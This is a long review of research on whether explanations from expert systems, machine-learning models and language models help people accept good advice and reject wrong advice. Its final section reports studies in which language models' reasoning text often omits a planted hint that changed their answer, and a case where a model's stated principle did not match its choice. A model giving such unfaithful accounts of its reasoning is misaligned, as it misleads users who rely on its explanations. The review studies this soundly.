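| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The physicians ranked explanation first of the questionnaire's 15 items and perfect diagnosis second to last. This does not mean that they valued explanations above accuracy. They did not demand that a program never be wrong, and they would not expect that of a colleague either. The questionnaire had no item for a lower standard of accuracy, such as "be right as often as a specialist".

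Teach and Shortliffe drew a bolder conclusion, that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. But the physicians surveyed were only stating what they wanted, and none of them had such a program to use. Their preferences were at least stable. Half of the people on the course filled in the questionnaire again afterward, when they had learned more about computing. Their average rating across all 15 abilities had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance was unchanged.

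Teach and Shortliffe recommended, among other things, that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Their questionnaire had no question about how physicians would respond to a persuasive explanation of bad advice.

### Which explanations changed auditors' minds

Fourteen years later, Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was still little evidence that explanations affected users' confidence. They asked 20 practicing auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three types of explanation, corresponding to the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN, respectively, could display.

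Suppose such a program warns that a company has overstated the money its customers owe it. A trace would list the rules and figures that led to the warning. A justification would explain why the rules make sense, for example that customers who are months late often never pay. A strategy explanation would describe the overall plan, such as checking the largest accounts first.

Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to auditors, and that justifications changed their attitudes the most. The finding supports what Clancey and Swartout had argued on other grounds, that a printed chain of rules leaves out something users want. It doesn't show that the auditors became better at auditing, because the study measured changes in their belief about the system's conclusions. An auditor who accepted a wrong conclusion because of a justification would have counted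 as a success for the justification.

They made this choice because they expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check for correctness. Acceptance is much easier to measure in such fields, where researchers often have no correct answers to compare decisions with. But a persuasive explanation is also most dangerous there, because a user who accepts bad advice may not find out for years.

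Psychologists have found that people tend to consider an outcome more likely after thinking through why it might happen, a tendency called the explanation effect. An auditor who reads why a company's customers might never pay could therefore become more confident in the program's warning, even if the warning was mistaken.

### Longer and more confident

In business forecasting, researchers had a better case for wanting users to accept more advice. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) reviews experiments in which students ignored good advice from a decision support system, a program that calculates advice from a model. They ignored it even when they could see that the program was outperforming them and when they were earning money for good results. Surveys of companies also found that managers often adjusted a program's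 sales forecasts and made them worse. This kind of under-reliance does harm, so an explanation that makes people leave a good forecast alone helps them.

Gönül and colleagues tested whether the form of an explanation affects how much people adjust a forecast. They gave 116 business students in Turkey graphs of 30 series of past figures. Each graph came with a program's forecast of the next value, a range meant to contain that value 95% of the time, and a written explanation. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance by how close these were to the program's.

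Every student received the same graphs and forecasts. Only the explanations differed: they were short or long, and expressed weak or strong confidence. The researchers had wondered whether confident wording might backfire, since nobody can be certain about a forecast, but both long explanations and confident ones made students more willing to accept the program's ranges.

Longer explanations may have contained more information, and the students did respond to how informative they found the explanations. Confident wording was a weaker reason to accept a forecast, because other students received the same forecast with a hesitant explanation, so the tone was no guide to whether one forecast was better than another. A developer could increase acceptance by changing only the wording, without improving the forecasts.

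A quarter of a century after the survey of physicians, the researchers wrote that almost no research had examined whether explanations help users accept advice wisely. They could have extended their own experiment to test this by comparing the students' adjustments with what happened next in each series. Students who used the explanations wisely would have adjusted the program's poor forecasts more than its good ones.

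### What happened when the advice was wrong

In an experiment published in 1991, Will tested whether users could reject bad advice by putting a deliberate fault in an expert system for petroleum engineers. The faulty system misled experienced engineers as well as novices, although one would expect experts to be the most likely to catch a program's mistakes.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, drew on the elaboration likelihood model to study how people come to follow such advice. According to this psychological theory, people may be persuaded by weighing the arguments or, with less effort, by relying on a cue such as the speaker's apparent authority. Of 71 people who received incorrect advice from an expert system, 36 agreed with it every time. The other 35 disagreed at least once, so this group could include people who rejected a single piece of wrong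 advice and accepted all the rest.

The people who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less when questioned afterward and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system. But the experiment did not control how hard people thought, so agreeing may have caused some of the lower effort, since someone who agrees with a conclusion from the start has less reason to read the argument for it. In either case, half of the participants never found fault with advice that was always wrong, and a more faithful or more complete explanation would have done little for people who were barely reading.

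Some of this trust comes from beliefs about computers. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice that supposedly came from either an expert system or a human adviser. People considered the expert system more objective and rational, even when the arguments were the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules.

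That last result suggests a possible problem with the rule trace. MYCIN displayed its rules so that a physician could inspect them. But if the look of a rule makes a problem seem simpler, it may also persuade some readers that there is nothing to inspect. People who always agreed with Dijkstra's faulty system also thought their cases were easy. The 1998 experiment did not test whether the rule format itself would lead people to accept more wrong advice.

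Even an explanation of why a system might err can lead people to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

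Suppose a student working alone would judge 70 of 100 slides correctly, while one aid judges 90 correctly and another 55. If an explanation of why aids make mistakes persuades the student to always follow the aid, the student gets 20 more slides right with the first aid and 15 fewer with the second. The student feels better informed in both cases, but the explanation corrects under-reliance on the first aid and causes over-reliance on the second.

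The students had learned a reason for the aid's errors, and knowing a reason for an error makes it look less alarming. To reject the aid's wrong advice, they would have needed to know which slides it was likely to get wrong.

### Experts who asked for reasons

Some people think before they agree with a program. In one experiment, 146 insolvency professionals, of whom 64 were partners and managers and 82 were less senior, used a working expert system on a complex problem of judgement. The system could define its terms, explain the relationships between pieces of evidence while the user was still entering information, and explain its recommendation afterward.

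Novices more often used the definitions and the explanations available during data entry, which could help them understand the problem before they saw any advice. Experts more often waited for the recommendation and then asked how the system had reached it. These choices make sense if novices needed to learn the subject while experts wanted to check a conclusion against their own.

Both groups could therefore use explanations purposefully, unlike the people in Dijkstra's experiment, who could recall so little. But people again followed the system's recommendations more closely when explanations were available, and the experts who made more use of the explanations given afterward followed the recommendations even more closely. The experts may have checked the reasoning and changed their minds for good reason, or the explanations may merely have been convincing. Only a comparison between good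 and bad recommendations could show which.

### Better diagnoses from explained probabilities

The best early evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from anesthesia. In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* tested INSITE, a program that explains the conclusions of belief networks. These networks link possible causes and findings by probabilities, and critics had long doubted that anyone could explain the arithmetic to a doctor. INSITE showed which findings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it and which mattered most, and it traced the chains of reasoning between the findings and the conclusion.

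The advice came from ALARM, a network of 37 variables that interprets the readings from a patient's monitors during surgery. Six residents and seven medical students each judged ten difficult cases:

1. They read a short description of the patient and the operation, along with nine monitor readings, and wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next.
2. They consulted ALARM. For half of the cases they could also ask INSITE for explanations.
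3. They wrote down their diagnoses and plans again.

An anesthesiologist who had worked on neither program judged which diagnoses were correct. This gave 65 judgements with explanations and 65 without.

| Change after consulting the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
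| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding mistakes. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that a doctor may not know what to make of an unexplained probability that conflicts with their own view, but that an explanation makes the change in probability understandable and therefore credible.

The numbers are small. The reported significance levels for the first two rows, 0.03 and 0.01, match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.03. Each person made ten of the 130 judgements, so the judgements were not independent, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker still.

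A larger limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, because they did not want to mislead anyone. They point out that better performance in their study therefore means closer agreement with the computer. In terms of the previous section's formula, the experiment could show whether people made better use of right advice, but not whether they got better at rejecting wrong advice, because they were given none. An explanation that made people believe anything ALARM told them would have improved their diagnoses just as much.

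One result does not fit that suspicion. People who saw explanations were more likely to rate ALARM's model of the case as too simple, in 24 judgements compared with 14 without explanations. The explanations showed them how many possibilities the network left out. If the explanations had only persuaded people, their opinions of the model would probably have improved or stayed the same. A doctor who knows that a network omits some condition has a reason to overrule it when the patient seems to have that condition. But this difference was also uncertain (p = 0.10), and the same people were becoming more confident in their decisions. Suermondt and Cooper listed as their first open question whether explanations of misleading advice would create false confidence or help users eliminate it.

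### Selling a film or describing it

One difficulty for Ye and Johnson was that an auditor's judgement is hard to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying recommender systems, which suggest films, books or songs, because people can report whether they liked a film.

Research in this field nevertheless began by measuring whether explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed users of the film recommender MovieLens 21 different ways of explaining a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a simple bar chart that grouped the ratings of people with similar tastes into good, middling and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right in the past came close behind. Several displays that used more statistics did worse than no explanation. The researchers also tried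 to find out whether explanations helped people choose films they would enjoy, but the results were inconclusive.

Unlike the bar chart, the statement about past accuracy would be the same for every film, so it could make all the recommendations more attractive but could not help anyone choose between them.

Bilgic and Mooney made this distinction explicit in 2005. An explanation can promote an item by persuading the user to try it, or it can help the user predict how satisfied they will be with it. They tested the second purpose with a book recommender. Users rated a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, with the title and author hidden, then rated it again after reading a description of the book. The two ratings would be close if the explanation had described the book well, and a first rating well above the second would mean that the explanation had oversold it.

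The ratings users expect to give after seeing an explanation also have to rise and fall with the ratings they give after reading the book. Suppose a user would give three books 5, 3 and 1 after reading them. If the explanations lead the user to expect a 3 for each, they are correct on average but useless for choosing among the books.

Bilgic and Mooney compared three explanations for book recommendations. One listed words from the book's description that matched the user's tastes, and another listed the books the user had rated earlier that most influenced the recommendation. The third was a chart of similar users' ratings, like the display that had come first in the MovieLens comparison. The chart led people to overestimate the books, while the other two helped them predict their own opinions more accurately. The second rating was only an estimate of satisfaction, because people gave it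 after reading a description rather than the book. Still, the results showed that the most persuasive display in one experiment could be a poor guide in another.

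## Do explanations of learned systems help people reject wrong advice?

Experiments with learned systems have mostly found that explanations do not help people reject wrong advice, and that some explanations lead people to accept more of it. From about 2018, more researchers deliberately included wrong advice and reported those results separately. The clearest exceptions are tasks in which the explanation lets people check the answer quickly or shows them how the system did on similar past cases.

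### A readable model whose errors people missed

A complete and accurate display of a simple model should be the easiest explanation to find fault with. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. One version used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Some people saw the multipliers and others saw only the prediction. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from the display.

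In the first experiment, people who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although most would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to produce a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the multipliers stayed closer to this price than people who could not, even though the display was entirely faithful to the model and contained the cause of the error, the $1.05 million added for three bathrooms.

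The second experiment cut prices to a tenth to match typical American ones and got the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they met the model, and those who could see the multipliers then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people were told in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the visible and hidden models almost disappeared for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers had kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

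A program could add such notes automatically by comparing each new case with the training examples. But each note is a warning about the case, and people could use it without an explanation of the advice.

### Advice that is right about as often as the user

Several earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that none had shown a person and a system together outperforming the system alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. An explanation that persuaded people to accept the system's answers without thinking would have raised the joint figure further.

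They therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, where the system was right 84% of the time, or answered 20 law school admission questions, where it was right 65% of the time. Some worked alone, some saw the system's advice and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by a person. For the law questions, it was a short written argument. Participants who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the system.

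On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the system's advice and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the person or the system alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave an accuracy of 88%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, with no significant gain from explanations.

This overall result combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people given explanations did about 5% better on wrong advice than people who saw only the system's confidence. Most people could spot the system's mistakes about books without help, so they may have learned early to ignore it. Unlike most doctors and loan officers, participants found out after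 each answer whether they had been right.

Better explanations did not solve the problem of people accepting wrong advice. Phrases chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by LIME. For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote equally concise ones, in the same tone, for the wrong answers, so wrong advice was as well presented as right advice. They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the doubtful advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

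### Doctors and confident users

Most of these participants were online workers judging everyday matters. Experts might be better at spotting an explanation that makes no sense. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that tested this. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians used a patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail.

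Without advice, participants were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw three cases with advice from a normal model and three with advice from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half also saw an image-based explanation with each prediction.

| Model giving the advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
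| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a protection against model errors, but the clinicians who had them still did much worse than clinicians with no advice. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it indicates about the model.

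Doctors may not look at the explanation when they need it most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* recorded where intensive care doctors looked as they treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations beside the unsafe ones. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without turning to the explanation to find out what.

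People who consider themselves knowledgeable may respond differently. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had 529 people play a game in which three diners split the bill and each orders a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. Lobster earns more points in any one round, but the other diners tend to copy the player's last order, so choosing it can reduce the player's points in later rounds. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish and, for some players, also showed a bar chart of the points it predicted for each choice. The researchers made some versions of the adviser unreliable.

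Overall, the charts did not change how often people followed the advice. The exception was the quarter of players who said they knew least about such games, who followed it about 40% of the time with charts and 30% without. Following it more often probably helped them, since even the least reliable adviser chose about as well as the average player. Among the quarter who said they knew most, the charts reduced awareness of what the other diners were doing. Players who said they knew more tended to score lower on a test of the game.

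Players did follow an unreliable adviser less often if they had to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behavior before it would recommend anything, but not if it did everything automatically. Schaffer and colleagues expected the bar charts to make the errors visible too, but they do not report that the charts made players more selective.

### What the pooled experiments found

Anyone combining experiments on explanations has to decide what to compare the explanations with. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), advice alone made people more accurate, and the results were inconclusive on whether explanations added anything. The researchers note that without the advice-only group, they would have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement.

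Schemmer and colleagues statistically combined the results of many experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. They found that people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but no better than people who received the same advice without explanations. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that explanations were more effective with text than with tables of data.

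The second, larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared each combination of person and system with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference.

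Neither average separates cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice. An explanation that helped people with right advice and harmed them equally with wrong advice, as in the law questions, would look harmless in both. An average can also hide kinds of explanation that work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with advice, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas that influenced its advice. The further gain from highlighting was not significant.

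In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in electronic products and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays, both with advice from an AI system. Adding heat maps that marked the suspicious area to this advice improved performance by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists.

The difference may arise because a worker who sees a mark on a circuit board can check that spot for a defect. A doctor who knows which area influenced the system may still have to work out the diagnosis.

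### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user check whether the advice is correct. Most explanation methods were built instead to describe how the system reached its output.

Suppose a system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze, trust the system or ignore it. If the system draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out, so the check can confirm the system's answer but not refute it.

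The same explanation format can let users check a system's answer in one task but not in another. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it rates a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the whole review to check the rating, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

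An explanation that allows perfect checking can make even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10% of the time at sorting pictures into 1,000 classes. A person who is right 80% of the time alone accepts its answer whenever it is right and otherwise works alone:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

A person who is right half the time would reach 0.55 in the same way. These users accept all the right advice and none of the wrong, so the system's many mistakes only take up their time in checking.

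Explanations that only describe the system's reasoning can fail in two ways. The system may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, and the explanation then gives no hint of the error. It may also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the user to reject good advice. Even a user who correctly rejects the advice still has to solve the problem without help.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the system's advice. In all five tasks where it did, the person and system together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when the advice came with a confidence score and no explanation. However, Fok and Weld could see the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, which may have influenced their decisions. A fairer test would have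 people classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

They also argue that an explanation of a single decision can be useful without being faithful to the system's reasoning, as long as the user can confirm the answer with it. This supports Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations, but only those that a user can test, which excludes a medical argument that merely sounds right.

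Many important decisions cannot be checked this way. Nobody can confirm today that an applicant will repay a loan over the next five years, and of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default. An explanation cannot show that the prediction is right, but it can expose a false input, such as a mistyped income, or a reason that the loan officer knows to be absurd.

### When checking costs less than solving

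People check advice only if it seems worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes users as weighing effort against benefit when they choose whether to do a task alone, check the advice, or simply accept it. Accepting takes the least effort but risks an error. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and when a right answer is worth something to the user.

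The experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the advice was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first of the five studies, highlighting paths made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could solve at a glance, or in medium mazes (25 by 25). In the hardest mazes (50 by 50), where highlighting saved the most work, people who saw highlighted paths followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the advice. Without explanations, people over-relied on the advice more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones.

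In the second study, the system described the path in words, such as "left, up, right". The description contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace every step themselves. They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who got no explanation.

The third study made errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice. The fourth offered 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and people over-relied on the advice less when the reward was larger. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

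These results explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the explanation saves little work. In Buçinca's experiment with meals, people given a list of ingredients still had to estimate the fat in each one and add it up.

The account fits the apartment experiments less well. It takes little effort to see that three bathrooms is odd for a one-bedroom apartment, yet people who could see the model often missed this until they read a note about it. Users also need to know what to check, even when checking is easy.

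The mazes also made wrong answers unusually easy to spot, because each came with a visibly impossible path. Mistakes by learned systems are seldom this easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that people will use an easy check when they have one, and that over-reliance is not simply a fixed habit. Whether LIME, SHAP or a heat map provides such a check depends on the task.

### Similar cases with and without their outcomes

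Users who cannot check an answer may still be able to check how the system does on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared feature scores with explanations that show such cases. In the study, 26 people judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or what profession a short biography described. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then again with advice, thinking aloud. They saw feature scores from LIME for half of the cases and, for the rest, the two most similar training examples, with the system's prediction and the true answer for each.

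The system was right on 62.5% of the cases.

| Task | Accuracy alone | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When the system explained its advice with similar cases, people did better than either they or the system did alone. Both similar cases and feature scores helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, feature scores made people less accurate than they had been without help, but similar cases did not. People must have done some reasoning of their own, because copying the true answers of the two similar cases would have made them only 60% to 63% accurate.

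The researchers' detailed counts suggest that the benefit came from cases where the system had misjudged both of the similar examples. When the system's advice was wrong, people reached the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions if it had misjudged both examples, but in only 9 of 33 if it had judged both correctly. The system never misjudged both examples when its advice was right, so two misjudged examples were a reliable sign of wrong advice, and people used it.

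The feature scores caused both problems that Fok and Weld describe. Some people who were right at first accepted wrong advice because they found the scores reasonable or could not judge them. Others rejected right advice because they disagreed with a score. In six of 95 decisions, people who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one after seeing feature scores, even though the system had agreed with them. Nobody did this when the system showed similar cases instead.

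The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them study the explanations more carefully than they would at work. Chen and colleagues call the numerical analysis exploratory, and the improvement on the income task was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reported a later and larger experiment that found no such benefit. In it, 274 people identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, first on their own and then with advice from a system that was right on seven of them. They saw the advice by itself, with the influential parts of the picture highlighted, with two similar pictures, or with both kinds of explanation.

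| | Advice alone | Highlighting | Similar pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after starting out wrong | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

Similar pictures, with or without highlighting, seem to have made people readier to accept advice of both kinds.

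One important difference between the two experiments is that the bird researchers left out the true species of the similar pictures and the system's predictions for them. Highlighting contains no such information, and they wanted a fair comparison of the explanation styles. Their participants therefore could not see whether the system had failed on similar birds. They saw two birds that looked like the one in question, roughly as anyone would expect whether the advice was right or wrong. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison does not prove that the missing labels caused the different results. An experiment that showed the same pictures with and without labels could settle the question.

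In a second part of the bird experiment, people guessed which species the system would name. When the system was wrong, they guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often with good similar pictures than with good highlighting. So the pictures better helped people predict the system's answer, but did not help them reject it. In an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, experts were more easily misled than others when similar pictures matched the system's wrong answer.

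Chen's result suggests that a loan officer might gain more from seeing the outcomes of similar past applications than from a list of influential features. For example, if the program had predicted repayment for two similar applicants who both defaulted, the officer could see this and check the new application more carefully. But a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If the program wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the bank will have few records that could reveal the mistake.

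## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any piece of advice, including wrong advice. Among earlier explanation programs, MYCIN could display only its own rules, and a reconstructive explainer could argue only from the knowledge its designers had given it. A language model also lets users ask follow-up questions in ordinary words. These abilities could make explanations more useful or merely more persuasive, depending partly on how the text relates to the calculation behind the advice.

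### Three kinds of text that look alike

Suppose a lending program refuses an application and displays a paragraph about the applicant's short job history. The loan officer cannot tell from the paragraph how it was produced.

A language model may write the reasons for a decision that an ordinary classifier has already made. Its explanation reflects the decision only through the information the developer passed on. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave a photograph of skin and another program's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked it for reasons for the diagnosis. GPT-4V received nothing about that program's calculations, so its text was an argument for the diagnosis, not a record of how the program reached it.

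A language model may instead make the decision and then explain its own answer. The same network produced both texts, so the explanation may contain information about how the model decides. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the stated reasons match the calculation that produced the answer.

Finally, the model may have written out its steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A language model calculates each piece of text from everything before it, so these steps can affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Lanham and colleagues cut the steps short or inserted mistakes into them, the effect on the answer differed substantially between tasks. If corrupting the steps doesn't change the answer, they probably did little to produce it.

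Many users never see the model's reasoning text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead, which may leave out something important.

### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

One common test of reasoning text plants a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version with three steps:

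1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again, but first state that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they choose at random.
3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the professor.

If adding a hint to a question changes a model's answer, an explanation that omits the hint leaves out a cause of that answer. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models. Of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

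Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The average was 53.9% for hints that test whether a model goes along with somebody's suggested answer.

A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss it. These percentages are approximate because a text can mention a hint without using it. In related work, Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

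*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But the omission can still mislead someone who is deciding whether to follow the model's advice. A doctor might type in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms. If the model agrees partly because of that suggestion, but its explanation cites only the symptoms, the doctor could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

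### Does the text help predict other answers?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving test, a form of counterfactual simulation. For example, if a model's decision about heart disease would change with the patient's age, a faithful explanation should mention age. That makes the model's answer for an older patient easier to predict.

The researchers had five other language models make such predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

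gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided.

Most of that information did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points for all five families. A model's own explanation is therefore slightly more informative than another model's, which is evidence of a modest link between the explanation and the model's calculation.

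Some explanations were worse than none. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

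The predictors in this test were language models, which can be poor substitutes for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, human participants also predicted answers better with explanations and became more confident. The explanations made them less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

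### What written reasons did to lay people's diagnoses

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested how an outside explanation affects decisions. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A program gave advice that was right for ten of the 12.

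Each person saw one of four displays. The simplest gave only the program's diagnosis and its confidence. The others each added one thing to this, either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the program, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V. Some people made a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and others saw the advice from the start. Without advice, people were right 69.7% of the time.

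| Display | Change when advice was right | Change when advice was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

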